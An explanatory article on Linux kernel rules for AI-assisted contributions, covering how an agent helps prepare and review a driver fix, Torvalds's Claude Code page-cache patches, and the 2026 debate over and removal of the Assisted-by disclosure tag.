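The last sentence of the description covers step 8. This admission is useful, though contributors may worry that it makes their patch look weak. It shows the maintainer what is left to do, and someone on the mailing list may own the card.

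The Fixes line needs checking as well. Developers who maintain older kernels use it to work out which versions have the bug. An agent can easily pick the last commit that touched the faulty line, which may only have changed its indentation, instead of the one that introduced the bug.

The agent leaves the sign-off to Ana and runs get_maintainer.pl. She should read the list it produces, because the script works from file names and past commits and can include people who touched the driver once, years ago.

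### Deciding whether it is a vulnerability

The last step is to choose where to send the patch. Contributors send fixes for ordinary bugs to the public mailing lists. Vulnerabilities have a separate reporting procedure, which can be private to give developers time to prepare a fix before attackers learn about the problem.

To tell the two apart, the assistant has to consult the kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model*, which sets out what the kernel does and doesn't protect against. By default, for example, the kernel lets ordinary users on the same machine keep their data private from one another, including their files, the contents of their programs' memory, what those programs are doing and the messages they exchange. The administrator can tighten or relax many of these defaults, and Linux distributions ship with their own.

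Tarreau wrote the threat model in May 2026 because automated tools were increasing the number of security reports, most of which described regular bugs, according to his commit message (Linux kernel documentation, 2026). Torvalds merged it three days after the commit date. Corbet, who sent it to Torvalds, wanted to publish it quickly "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" it (Linux kernel documentation, *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, 2026).

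Attackers have often exploited use-after-free bugs, so an assistant that goes by the type of error will probably call Ana's bug a vulnerability. But only an administrator can detach the driver, and an administrator can already read every user's files. The bug doesn't appear to give anyone access they lack, so Ana should report it as a regular bug. This would change if an ordinary user could trigger the cleanup, for example by sending the driver a certain command, because that user might then be able to read or corrupt someone else's memory.

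If Ana reports a regular bug as a vulnerability, she takes up the time of the few people who handle security reports. If she posts a real vulnerability to a public list, attackers can read it as soon as the maintainers can.

### Why the assistant never sends anything

The rule that the assistant "must never send anything itself" covers bug reports as well as patches.

So far, all the work has been on Ana's computer, where she can delete a bad commit or rewrite a message. She can't take back an email to a public mailing list, which goes to many people and stays in archives permanently. If the agent had misjudged a vulnerability and sent the email itself, the damage would have been done before Ana knew about it. The rule also limits the number of reports, because a person who has to read each one before sending it will send fewer than an agent could.

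The rule, like the rest of the document, only works if the agent reads and follows it. Ana can enforce it by running the agent without access to her email password, so that it can't send a patch.

### What "reviewing all AI-generated code" involves

The coding-assistants document requires a review but doesn't define it. The generated-content document comes closer to a definition by saying that contributors should understand their work and be able to defend it. Ana should therefore be able to answer a maintainer's questions about any line without going back to the agent.

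Although the exnet fix changes only one word, Ana has to know what the new function does, including that it can wait forever. If `exnet_remove()` held a lock that the job also needed, the cleanup would wait for the job while the job waited for the lock, and the machine would hang. Ana has to check which locks the job takes and whether the cleanup holds any of them. The test might not reveal the problem, for example if the job takes the lock only after the card reports an error.

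Ana should also look at code the agent didn't change. Suppose the driver makes the same call when the computer goes to sleep, just before it cuts the power to the card. The job could then try to read from a switched-off card. This is a separate bug, and each patch should solve one problem, so it needs its own patch and test. An agent asked only about memory errors might not have mentioned it.

Deleted lines need as much attention as new ones. In 2025, Levin's LLM dropped a `__read_mostly` marker, and someone who read only the new code would have seen no sign of the removal.

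Reviewing code this way takes far longer than generating it, and the difference grows with the size of the patch. Ana might spend an hour on her one-word fix. At that rate, few people would properly review a 2,000-line driver before sending it. Corbet has worried on social media that people who submit a lot of machine-generated code won't be able to maintain it, and won't care enough about code they didn't write to stay and fix its problems. A thorough review leaves submitters better prepared to repair the code later, but it can't do much to make them care about it.

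### Torvalds's patches for reading files

On 10 October 2026, Torvalds published eight patches that he had produced with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He had already used AI in August to help fix a bug in a driver for Intel graphics chips, although Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* called the October work his first such patch. The August fix was a single line, which took him 18 boots of the machine to find, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Creator Linus Torvalds Just Used AI to Fix a Kernel Bug*. The October series is more informative because it is much larger and he recorded who did what.

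The patches deal with the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copy of recently read file data. Rudra (2026), in *Linus Torvalds Says He Likes Using AI*, explains that each read first takes hold of the cached data, so that the kernel won't reuse that memory, and then releases it. Both actions change a shared counter. When many threads read the same file, they all update the same counter and slow each other down.

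Torvalds measured the effect on his laptop, which has four processor cores and can run eight threads at once. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Experiments with AI-Generated Kernel Code, Sees 3x Speedup* (2026) gives these figures for repeated reads of 16 bytes from one file:

| Threads | Reads per second before | Reads per second after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 8 million | Nearly 9 million |
| 4 | 9–12 million | 25–26 million |
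| 8 | About 10 million | 30–33 million |

With the old code, eight threads together completed only about a quarter more reads than one thread. The patches roughly tripled the speed with eight threads but made little difference with one.

Matthew Wilcox had raised the problem in 2024 because of a customer's workload, and other developers had since tried to solve it. In October 2025, Shutsemau (2025), in *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, proposed a faster method for short reads. The method copied the data without incrementing its reference count, then checked a second counter to see whether the kernel had removed anything from the cache during the copy.

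Pedro Falcato spotted a possible race condition, an error that depends on the order of events on different processors. The kernel might free the memory during the copy and give it to a program that protects secrets by hiding its memory even from the kernel. The copy would then fail. He called the race rare and "possibly theoretical". Torvalds asked him why the second counter wouldn't catch this. The counter can show that the copied data is out of date, but the kernel checks it only after the copy, and in Falcato's scenario the kernel could crash before that check.

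In the same discussion, according to Torvalds's reply to him, Hildenbrand said he would rather wait for a different solution that delays the kernel's reuse of freed memory. Others kept trying to reduce the overhead of updating the first counter. Ilya Gladyshev sent the fifth version of a patch for this in June 2026, and Morton passed on comments from an AI review in reply.

Torvalds's series takes the approach that Hildenbrand preferred. When data leaves the cache, the kernel waits briefly before reusing the memory, so a reader can finish copying without holding anything. This should also prevent the race that Falcato described, because nobody else can get the memory during the copy. The drawback is that some memory sits idle, which matters most when memory is short and the kernel is clearing the cache to free some. Torvalds included the drawbacks of this delay in a long list of unresolved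 issues, along with memory allocation, compatibility and possible regressions. He also reported that the patches add work in some cases, especially when the data isn't in the cache.

### What Torvalds and Claude Code each did

According to the commit message, Claude Code, directed by Torvalds, wrote the code, the test programs and the first draft of the message. The measurements "were run on my machine", which both Rudra and Linuxiac take to mean that Torvalds ran them himself.

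Claude Code also did the review behind the list of unresolved issues, so the case is good evidence that an AI tool can help to criticise its own patches, at least when an expert directs it. It is weaker evidence about human review, because Torvalds didn't describe which of the problems he found himself, how closely he read the code or what he told the agent to change. His most visible contribution was his judgement in choosing the problem and in deciding that the result was still an experiment. Developers had struggled with the problem for two years, and he had taken part in the 2025 discussion of how to solve it. He kept the result on a separate branch with no release planned for it, and as of 12 October it was not in mainline.

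His message also shows the openness that step 8 asks for, although the nine steps don't strictly apply because a speed improvement isn't a bug fix. He stated that he had tested only on his laptop, with one file system (ext4) and with some of the kernel's security protections switched off. News coverage left out much of this detail. Tom's Hardware and the French site Developpez.com, in *Malgré les réticences, Linus Torvalds publie son premier correctif pour le noyau*, both put a 23-fold gain on a synthetic test in their headlines. A gain of that size is plausible on a machine with many more cores than a laptop, since the old code benefits little from extra threads. But few programs spend all their time reading the same few bytes of one file, and Developpez.com expected the real effect to be much smaller and to benefit mainly servers.

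One patch series by Linux's creator can't show how well the rules work for everyone else. Torvalds could recognise a bad suggestion about the page cache more easily than almost anyone, while a newcomer with the same tool could produce eight patches that look just as professional without knowing which were wrong. The series also can't show how long he would have needed without Claude Code, or how many faults his own code would have had.

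The day before the commit's date, Torvalds told a conference in Prague that he really likes using AI. He said it is improving the kernel's code, but that the load it puts on maintainers has become a real problem.

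## Disclosing AI use with the Assisted-by tag

In the message with his October patches, Torvalds described in several sentences what Claude Code had done. The rules at that time called for only a single Assisted-by line. Kernel developers spent much of July 2026 arguing about what that line should contain and whether anyone needed it.

### The format

The official example, which named Claude, Coccinelle and Sparse, followed a template in the April version of the Linux kernel documentation:

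```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The template separates the agent from the model because one agent can often run several models, sometimes from different companies. The square brackets mark an optional list of specialised analysis tools. Besides Coccinelle and Sparse, the documentation suggested smatch and clang-tidy, which search C code for likely mistakes. The list excluded everyday tools such as editors, presumably because nearly every patch involves them.

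Few people used the tag's optional part, which names analysis tools. On 7 July, Stoakes searched the kernel's whole history and found 30 Assisted-by lines that named one. Hildenbrand wasn't surprised, since developers normally mention such tools in the patch description and include their Coccinelle scripts there.

The documentation was inconsistent about whether the tag was required. The coding-assistants document only recommended it, using the word "should". But by July, the guide to submitting patches required users of "any sort of advanced coding tool" to add the tag, and warned that leaving it out "may impede the acceptance of your work". That paragraph is visible in a patch by the kernel developer Jeff Layton.

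### What the information was for

The policy's stated purpose is to track the role of AI, which requires statistics, but nobody in the July discussion said they were collecting any. When Brauner asked whether the plan was to publish model rankings on LWN, Corbet, who edits LWN, replied that it "wasn't in my plans".

Corbet also recalled the earlier argument that developers could trace one LLM's commits after an adverse copyright ruling or a run of similar security flaws. He would not guess whether this would ever be useful. Krzysztof Kozlowski, another kernel developer, doubted the copyright reason. In his reply to Babka, he asked whether anyone would really go through the history and revert the commits after such a ruling.

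Reviewers had a different use for the tag, deciding how to review a patch, and this became the main reason for keeping it. Kroah-Hartman wrote that he doesn't care about statistics and wants to know "how do I review this patch". Pinchart uses the information to decide both how and how soon to review a patch.

These purposes require different information. Developers who want to find every commit by a faulty model need the model's name in the permanent history. Reviewers need to know what the LLM did, but only until the patch is merged. The April tag was designed for the first purpose. It named the exact model but did not record whether the model had written one test or the whole patch.

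### How much help counts

The rules never specified how much AI help required the tag. In July 2025, before the tag existed, Rostedt had proposed treating AI as another developer and crediting it whenever developers would credit a person for the same help. Developers could then rely on their existing habits about whom to credit. But they credit people in several ways, and Cook replied that an existing tag such as Suggested-by could cover some of what an LLM does. The Assisted-by tag did not distinguish between kinds of help.

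A year later the question was still open. Boris Burkov, who had already tagged some of his own patches, listed seven ways of using an LLM and asked which of them called for the tag:

| What the author did | Burkov's view |
|---|---|
| Had an LLM generate the patch in one go | Tag |
| Had an LLM write the patch, then carefully reviewed every line | Tag |
| Explored possible designs with an LLM, then wrote the patch by hand | No tag so far |
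| Debugged or reproduced a problem with an LLM, then understood it and wrote the fix by hand | No tag so far |
| Had an LLM review a patch written by hand | No tag so far |
| Used an LLM to research existing code | No tag needed |
| Learned something from the AI overview above Google's search results | No tag needed |

Burkov left the tag off in the middle three cases because he thought nearly every patch would otherwise have it, making it meaningless. He offered to change his practice if others disagreed. Stoakes thought only the first two cases mattered.

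The other guidance didn't settle the question. The test in the generated-content document, whether a meaningful amount of the contribution came from a tool, gives roughly Burkov's answers. The guide to submitting patches covered tools used "in the creation of your patch", which could easily include the design and debugging cases. Darrick Wong, who also reviews kernel patches, said he would like a tag to record uses such as "finding bugs in the original commit", which is close to the debugging case. So two experienced developers would have tagged the same patch differently, each with some support in the documentation.

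Jori Koolstra, a new contributor, asked whether developers would also have to tag Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches. Contributors may get comments from such a system without asking for them. If acting on those comments counted as AI assistance, the tag would soon be on most patches in the parts of the kernel where AI reviews every submission.

Burkov's list also has a gap between its second and third cases. Suppose an assistant drafts a function for Ana and she rewrites it line by line until little of the draft is left. The generated-content document counts a generated file as tool output even after a person has cleaned it up, so she should disclose it. But an LLM might have contributed more to a patch she wrote by hand after discussing the design with it, and under Burkov's reading that patch would need no tag.

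Hildenbrand had a more basic objection to distinguishing patches by who typed the code. If someone tells an LLM exactly what to do and would have typed the same thing anyway, Hildenbrand wrote, the tag helps him no more than crediting a text editor with "Assisted-by: vim" would. He later guessed that most tagged patches fell somewhere between Burkov's first two cases, but added that nobody really knows. The difference between those two cases matters most to a reviewer, because in the first nobody may have read the code, but both got the same Assisted-by line.

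The same problem came up when Burkov asked about LLMs that write the English in a patch or an email, a question that got no agreed answer. If a developer uses an LLM to translate a commit message, the tag is accurate, but a reviewer who sees it may well suspect the code.

### Could anyone enforce it?

The July argument started after Koolstra read the coding-assistants document and followed its rule by naming the model he used on some clean-up commits. On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, complained that the git history had become like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. He would have preferred to end disclosure altogether because, he said, most people other than core contributors ignored the rule. As a compromise, he proposed "Assisted-by: LLM", so that reviewers would still know to be careful.

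Layton posted a patch the next day that removed the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed the rule, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody could say why the project wanted the information. Kroah-Hartman replied 35 minutes later, asking him not to remove it because the tag was "useful already for many patches in my subsystems" and he expected to use it more. He did not mind if contributors made up a name to put in the tag. He said he could ask if he suspected undisclosed AI use, and if people lied, "that's on them".

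Babka thought the disclosure rule was unenforceable. Even when a patch shows many signs of AI, its sender can deny it, and the maintainer has no proof. He believed this had already happened in memory management. If disclosure brings extra scrutiny, people have a reason not to disclose. Babka therefore wanted to drop the tag and let maintainers give low priority to whatever they judged to be slop.

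Pinchart replied that hiding AI use has drawbacks too, because kernel development depends on trust, and maintainers will hold contributors who deceive them to a higher standard or reject their patches outright. He hoped that most people who knew the rule would follow it, and joked that a small delay in review couldn't matter much to people who claim large productivity gains from LLMs.

The two incentives affect different people. A contributor who expects to send patches for years has a reputation to protect, and a maintainer can lose confidence in someone without proving anything. Wong, for example, said he looks at all the tags on a patch and how well the sender answers his questions, and puts less effort into replying if the text is obviously AI-generated and the Assisted-by tag is missing. Someone who sends one patch and leaves has little to lose from this.

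Kozlowski therefore expected that slop would never have the tag, and that on a reasonable contribution it would make him suspicious for no good reason. If he is right, reviewers who rely on the tag will focus their scrutiny on the contributors who need it least. Pinchart thought the suspicion might be justified. He had heard experienced developers say that they do whatever a reviewer asks without really trying to understand it, and he was wary of what such developers would do with an LLM.

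Stoakes had some evidence against Kozlowski's prediction that slop would never have the tag. After a surge of AI-generated patches in memory management, he reported that many senders did add the tag, and that he had just pushed back on a tagged series that seemed to be entirely generated. That series is enough to refute the prediction, but it can't show how often slop is tagged, and Stoakes gave no figures. He added that it would have helped to know what the LLM had done in the series.

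Stoakes also valued the tag because it made AI use easier to bring up. When a patch has no tag, a maintainer who asks about AI may seem to be accusing the sender. Stoakes had once raised the subject in what he considered a blatant case, and other developers had second-guessed him at exhausting length. A sender who includes the tag has already raised the matter, and if it is missing, the maintainer can at least point to the rule. Kozlowski saw little value in information that the project couldn't enforce, while Stoakes summarised his position as "Some information > no information".

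That holds for a maintainer who treats a missing tag as no information, but it is riskier for one who takes a missing tag as a sign that a person wrote the patch. Hildenbrand said that when he doesn't see the tag, he has no idea whether the author used an LLM, partly because the documentation only says "should". When he does see it, he said, he still has no idea how the author used one.

Carvalho Chehab, like Kozlowski, didn't think the tag helped. He said he doesn't care how a patch was made as long as it passes his review, and that careless AI patches are usually easy to recognise. He compared their descriptions to the work of a literature professor newly hired as a junior programmer. He suggested teaching Sashiko to flag such patches, which he expected to be more reliable than asking people to add a tag. Sashiko would probably catch pointless comments and renamed variables, but those are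 typical of particular models, and a patch without them can still be wrong.

### Where to put it

Several developers accepted the need for disclosure but not for a permanent record. Layton suggested putting the disclosure in the cover letter or, for a single patch, in the notes that git removes. He argued that authors could explain their use of an LLM in more detail there without filling the history with tags. Pinchart said he could manage without a tag if the patch arrived with the information in readable form. Stoakes preferred a standard line because he could see it at once and search for it, which is harder with "vague paragraphs".

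Brauner wanted to let each subsystem set its own disclosure rules. Some subsystems already have a document that describes their maintainers' expectations, and he invited the memory-management developers to write one with as much detail as they needed. He didn't want to chase people in his own subsystem for comments he had no use for. This approach would suit maintainers, who work in very different ways, but it would suit contributors less, because a patch series that touches three subsystems could fall under three disclosure rules.

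### From model names to "LLM"

Almost no one defended including the model name in the tag. Kroah-Hartman, who argued hardest for the tag, pointed out on 3 July that some people might like to show off their model, while some companies won't let employees name it. Ts'o added that a developer might be testing an unreleased product whose name isn't public. The April rule therefore called for information that some contributors weren't free to give. Ts'o also noted that the coding tool was starting to matter as much as the model, since the same LLM can run in different tools.

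A description of what the LLM did was much more popular. Hildenbrand had sketched four examples on the first day, including this one:

```
Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases
```

Two others covered translating a commit message and cleaning up logic. The last was for a patch that the LLM had written entirely and the sender did not understand at all.

Stoakes, Pinchart, Koolstra and Wong liked this format. On 7 July Hildenbrand drafted rules that would have required contributors who used AI to generate "significant portions of code, comments, or patch descriptions" to add the tag with a brief description of use. Naming the model would have been optional. The draft would have replaced "should" with "must" and answered Burkov's question about language, but people would still have had to decide what "significant" meant. Hildenbrand wanted to hear more opinions before sending it as a patch.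 Stoakes urged him to send something simple soon, to end what he called a "never-ending talking shop".

The simpler change went ahead because fewer people had to agree on it. Brauner suggested merging his original patch, which everyone seemed to accept, and discussing the description separately. On 22 July he told Corbet to reword the message as he saw fit and resubmit it.

When he posted the patch that day, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, wrote that he didn't think it was his role to set this sort of policy and wanted to be sure of a consensus. He asked the Technical Advisory Board, where the policy had started, whether it agreed. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by lines from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would stop that. With the line removed, the commit history would not show the disclosure even if the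 contributor had followed the rule.

Ryabitsev replied within the hour with another variation, which he had already used in b4, a program that developers use to handle emailed patches:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

He had found it easy to teach an agent to write this. The fixed keywords give a reviewer less detail than Hildenbrand's comments, but a program can count them. Ryabitsev did not ask Corbet to include the idea in this version.

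Corbet recorded Brauner's patch on 3 August, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2026). Five developers had added their Reviewed-by. Two of them, Layton and Carvalho Chehab, had argued that the tag wasn't worth having. The patch changed the template to this:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The new official example was "Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse". Torvalds merged the change, which Corbet called a "(hopefully) consensus change", on 20 August for Linux 7.3. The same set of updates adapted checkpatch.pl, because Layton had noticed that it flagged the new format. The first release candidate for 7.3 followed on 30 August (sk, 2026, *Linux Kernel 7.3 RC1 is Officially Released*). Versions 7.0 to 7.2 had the April format.

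The rest of the attribution section did not change. It still used the word "should", set no threshold, and gave tracking the role of AI as the only purpose, although the new tag recorded less about that role and the people who had saved the tag wanted it for reviews. For bug fixes, however, the rule became stricter on 4 August, when Kroah-Hartman recorded Tarreau's nine-step procedure. In the summer version of the procedure, the tag was part of a mandatory step.

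The summer tag did not last long. By early November it was gone from the coding-assistants document.

### Comparing the options

The developers had five main options, which differ in how useful they are to a reviewer of a new patch, a developer who traces a bug to that patch years later, and a researcher who wants to know how much of the kernel was written with AI help.

| Form of disclosure | Reviewer | Later bug hunter | Researcher |
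|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model name (April 2026) | Learns that the author used AI, but not for what | Can search for other commits that name the same model | Can count disclosed use by product |
| "LLM" alone (summer 2026) | Learns that the author used AI, but not for what | Can find tagged commits, but not those of one model | Can count disclosed use |
| "LLM" with a description (proposed) | Learns which parts need the closest look | Can see whether AI had a hand in the faulty part | Can separate kinds of use, most easily with fixed keywords |
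| Cover letter or temporary notes | Learns as much as the author cares to explain | Has to find the original email | Has to match emails to commits |
| Nothing | Has to guess or ask | Has to guess | Has to estimate from writing style or surveys |

The description is better for reviewers than either tag the kernel adopted. Suppose Ana writes a new function for her exnet driver by hand and has an agent write its tests. With "Assisted-by: LLM", Ben may spend an hour looking for machine errors in the function. With "LLM # tests", he can review the function as he would any of Ana's work and check that the tests would fail if the function were broken. A cover letter gives him the same information and lets Ana explain what she checked.

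The model name helps a later bug hunter in one situation, when a particular model makes the same mistake in many places. Ben could list every commit that names the model and check them for that mistake. With the summer tag, he would have to check every AI-assisted commit. Either search would miss patches whose authors left the tag off or whose maintainer removed it, so he couldn't conclude that the rest of the kernel was safe. Searching for the faulty code itself would often be more effective, because it finds the mistake whoever made it.

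Information in a cover letter is harder to find later, but the mailing list archives keep the whole discussion. Many commits include a link or message ID for the email that carried the patch, so someone investigating a single commit can find the author's explanation in a few minutes. Searching these explanations across all commits would require a program that collects the emails and interprets free text, because git alone can't do it.

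These options are least useful to researchers, because they all measure disclosure rather than use. If the number of tags doubles between two releases, contributors might be using AI more or disclosing it more often, or a maintainer might have stopped removing the tags. In July, Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in the first release candidate for 7.2, about 5% of the total, but he had to ask the mailing list how many commits people thought had actually involved AI.

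## Why the disclosure tag was dropped, and what to disclose now

After discussing LLMs for most of the day, developers at the Maintainers Summit in Prague agreed on 8 October 2026 to stop requiring the short tag, "Assisted-by: LLM", which had been in mainline for seven weeks. This account comes from Corbet's LWN report, which Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) summarises. The developers still wanted to know how contributors had made their patches, but many headlines left that out.

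### One commit in ten

LWN counted Assisted-by tags in the 7.3 cycle up to the seventh release candidate and found them on 1,884 of 18,533 non-merge commits, or about 10%. LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted work was surely much higher. At the summit, Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs.

These figures don't show that most of those people were hiding something, because the 10% is a share of commits and the 90% is a share of people. Suppose ten developers send ten patches each, and nine of them use an LLM. If each of the nine uses it for only one patch and tags that patch, 9 of the 100 patches have the tag, and the figures look much like the kernel's even though everyone followed the rule. If the nine use it for every patch, 90 patches should have the tag, and a count of 10 would mean that people left it off 80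 times.

Airlie's guess may also include uses that didn't call for a tag, such as asking a chatbot to explain old code. The count is more reliable, but it can miss disclosures because at least one maintainer had been removing the tag before applying patches.

The share of tagged commits had also doubled since the previous cycle. In July, Corbet had found the tag on about 5% of the commits in the first release candidate for 7.2. Contributors may have been using AI more, or disclosing it more consistently. If disclosure had improved, the developers dropped the rule as more people were starting to follow it.

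Still, a reviewer couldn't learn much from a missing tag. Suppose that half of all patches involved AI (nobody knows the real share). Out of 100 patches, 50 would involve AI, and 10 of those would have the tag. Of the 90 patches without it, 40 would involve AI, so a reviewer who saw no tag could lower the estimated chance of AI involvement only from 50% to 44%.

### Why contributors left it out

Some contributors had never read the rule. Corbet had tried to fix this in March 2026, when the main guide to submitting patches still didn't mention AI. His *[PATCH] docs* added a short passage about the tag "in the hope that a few more contributors will see it". AI assistants didn't reliably read the rules either, so someone who left the commit message to an agent could omit the tag without knowing it existed.

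Others knew the rule but kept quiet about using LLMs, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit it and worried that a mandatory tag might scare people away from the tools. This worry is a reason to drop the tag only if kernel developers should use LLMs, which Torvalds believes but some of his colleagues doubt.

Leaving the tag out also rarely had consequences. The guide warned that doing so could delay a patch, but few maintainers asked submitters about AI.

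Better documentation would have reached people who didn't know the rule, but it wouldn't have reassured those who feared the reaction to disclosure. Stricter enforcement would probably have frightened them more. Moving the disclosure to the cover letter helps a little because it keeps it out of the permanent history, but a reviewer who might react badly still reads the cover letter.

### Enforce it or drop it

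In July, Corbet had written that the project should either find a way to seriously enforce the rule or drop it. He told the summit much the same.

Enforcement would have been difficult because, as Babka had pointed out in July, a maintainer can't prove that someone used AI. A script can check a tag's format, but not whether an untagged patch should have one.

The developers could also have kept the tag for anyone willing to use it. Shuah Khan told the summit that she still found it useful, and the argument about missing tags doesn't refute her. A reviewer who saw the tag knew that the author had used an LLM, and 1,884 commits in the 7.3 cycle carried it. But Brauner said the tag was now pointless, and most of the room agreed that it was no longer worth keeping.

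Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. A maintainer who explains a mistake to a newcomer hopes the newcomer will learn from it, and that effort may be wasted on someone who pastes the explanation into a chatbot. But if the tag got people more help, some would add it falsely, and maintainers couldn't check it any more easily than Assisted-by.

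### Levin's patch and Kroah-Hartman's change of position

Levin added the tag to the policy in December 2025 and posted the patch to remove it on 9 October 2026. He explained that the summit had reached a consensus to deprecate the tag, so the text requiring it should be removed. The discussion passed 50 messages and was still going a week later.

He then revised the patch. Linuxiac reports that the new version cited the 10% figure and attributed it to many contributors not knowing about the requirement and others leaving the tag out on purpose. The new version also removed the code for handling the tag from checkpatch.pl.

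Kroah-Hartman supported the removal, although he had been the tag's strongest defender in July. When Layton complained then that not everyone followed the rule, Kroah-Hartman answered, "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted by Pinchart). Three months later, the summit had concluded that the project wasn't getting people to follow it. Kroah-Hartman had also wanted to keep the tag because it helped him review patches in his own subsystems. That reason is harder to dismiss, since it would still apply to any patch that had the tag.

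### Pinchart's objection and Torvalds's reply

Pinchart argued that the project still needed to set clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors chose not to follow them. He wanted to replace the tag with another way of disclosing AI use.

In July, Pinchart had argued that contributors who don't disclose "when they're told they should" lose the trust of maintainers. That argument depends on having a rule, because a contributor who uses AI and doesn't say so has misled the maintainer only if there was a clear request to disclose it. The maintainer can then hold it against them. So a rule may be useful even if it is hard to enforce.

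Torvalds replied sarcastically on 13 October, telling Pinchart to stop using compilers, write his submissions in assembly language, and give up his text editor for commit messages. He called "don't use AI for X" an "idiotic concept" and wrote that the project wouldn't make "stupid rules" against using tools. He expects developers to do their best and understand what they submit, whatever they used to write it.

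This is a reasonable argument against banning AI tools, but Pinchart mainly asked for disclosure, and a developer who has to name a compiler can still use it. Reviewers also don't have to read what a compiler produces, which weakens the comparison, as came up in the earlier debate over whether AI is just another tool.

The reply also fits poorly with what Torvalds had said in January, when he argued that careless people would never label their patches and that the kernel's documentation is for people who act in good faith. By that standard, the fact that some people would ignore a disclosure rule isn't a strong objection to it. Pinchart was making nearly the same point.

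A better answer to Pinchart would have been that the project had tried a standard tag, that most reviewers had got little from it, and that another document, on tool-generated content, already described what contributors should disclose. That document, which Levin's patch did not change, gives Pinchart most of what he wanted, except a standard line that a maintainer can spot at a glance.

Torvalds's standard, that people should understand their code, is hard to apply to a stranger. At the summit he said it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute code. According to a passage from LWN that LPAR reproduces, he said that Kroah-Hartman and others had spent years teaching people how to contribute, and that it was time to stop. Stoakes had similarly predicted in July that newcomers would start with no trust and have to build it up. He didn't like the idea, but he considered the flood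 of AI slop an existential problem for open source.

Torvalds also told the summit that he ends each LLM session by having the model spend a couple of hours cleaning up the code, for example making sure that the comments match. A free account doesn't allow that much work. Corbet asked whether this might cut off bright new developers, and Torvalds answered that the project only wants serious developers, which includes having access to enough resources. LPAR concluded that people will need corporate backing to work on Linux. That goes too far, because no kernel rule requires anyone to use an LLM. But a student with a free account may well send rougher patches than a professional with a large budget, and honest disclosure gives the student one way to earn a reviewer's trust.

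### Which rules apply now

By 5 November, the coding-assistants document in the official Linux kernel documentation no longer had the summer version's section on attribution or its instruction to add the tag to bug fixes. The rest of the text was unchanged.

The change most likely belongs to Linux 7.4. Linuxiac reported that nobody had merged it by 16 October, and Torvalds announced the second release candidate for 7.4 on 8 November. He publishes candidates about a week apart, so the 7.4 merge window must have covered roughly the second half of October. Linux 7.3 therefore probably shipped with the summer text.

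An agent reads whatever copy of the rules it has, so if Ana's copy of the source is version 7.3, her agent may find the summer text and add an Assisted-by line. The November document doesn't forbid the tag, but checkpatch.pl may flag the line because Levin's revised patch removed the script's special treatment of the tag. Ana can delete the line and update her copy.

Levin's patch was also meant to remove the requirement from the guide to submitting patches, where the wording had been strictest. Contributors still need the sign-off, which is a separate requirement.

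The main guidance on disclosure is now the generated-content document, which never required a tag, as another developer had pointed out to Brauner in July. The generated-content document's history in the Linux kernel documentation (2026) shows that Stoakes's patch to link it with the coding-assistants document went in on 22 July. The link is more important now because the November coding-assistants document has no rule on disclosure, and the link leads readers to one.

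The summit's suggestion about cover letters isn't in the November coding-assistants document, which doesn't mention them. The guidelines in the generated-content document already covered them before the summit, and still call for contributors to be transparent about where their content came from "in cover letters and changelogs", where "changelog" means the commit message. The developers in Prague agreed that the commit message doesn't need this information, so they would be satisfied with disclosure in the cover letter alone.

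### What the headlines got wrong

Some coverage suggested that contributors no longer have to mention AI. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quoted XDA Developers as reporting that "people no longer have to declare their LLM usage". On 26 October, Antipov (2026) wrote in a Russian headline that Linux would stop asking whether AI wrote the code (*Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ. Главное, чтобы разработчик понимал результат*). The Linux Stans article has a similar title, but it explains that maintainers still want to know whether AI was used.

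The developers dropped the tag but still expect openness. Under the generated-content document, contributors should "choose transparency" when in doubt. Posch was more accurate in her headline, which mentioned only the tag, although the change was not yet in mainline when she wrote.

The headlines are partly true. The guidelines describe what the community expects, but nobody checks whether contributors follow them. Maintainers also can no longer point to a missing disclosure tag, because there is no standard one. They can still ask how someone made a patch, and can reject it without a detailed review if the sender can't explain it.

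### What to disclose

How much a contributor should write depends on what the AI did. The generated-content document in the Linux kernel documentation covers the common cases:

| What the AI did | What the contributor should write |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling or grammar, completed names, reformatted code | Nothing, unless it would help the reviewer |
| Wrote or translated the commit message | That it did so |
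| Found the bug, while a person wrote the fix | The name of the tool, in the commit message |
| Wrote a function or a file, even if a person cleaned it up later | Which tool, which parts it affected, and how the contributor tested the result |
| Wrote most of the code from a few prompts | The same, and the prompts |
| Wrote most of the code in a long session | The same, with a summary of the prompts and of the help it gave |

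The rows on commit messages and bugs cover cases that the July discussion of the tag had left open. Burkov had asked about LLMs that write the English in a patch. Under the guidelines, a commit message that an LLM wrote or translated counts as tool-generated, but grammar corrections don't. He had also been leaving the tag off when an LLM helped him debug a problem and he wrote the fix by hand. A tool that found the problem should now be named in the commit message, no matter who wrote the fix. The stated reasons are that the tool gets credit, which Brauner would probably call free advertising, and that other developers can learn about it.

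The guidelines are less clear about the instructions that many developers reuse in every session with their agents. These could count as part of "the input to the tools you used", which the document suggests including. But Torvalds resisted suggestions at the summit to publish his own material. He said it took him six months to set up his tool so that it stopped giving bad responses, and that each developer has to go through the process separately. A contributor can probably leave such instructions out unless they explain something odd about the patch.

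Maintainers can ask for more information than the guidelines suggest, such as how the model was trained. Contributors should therefore check whether the part of the kernel they are changing has its own rules.

### What to write today

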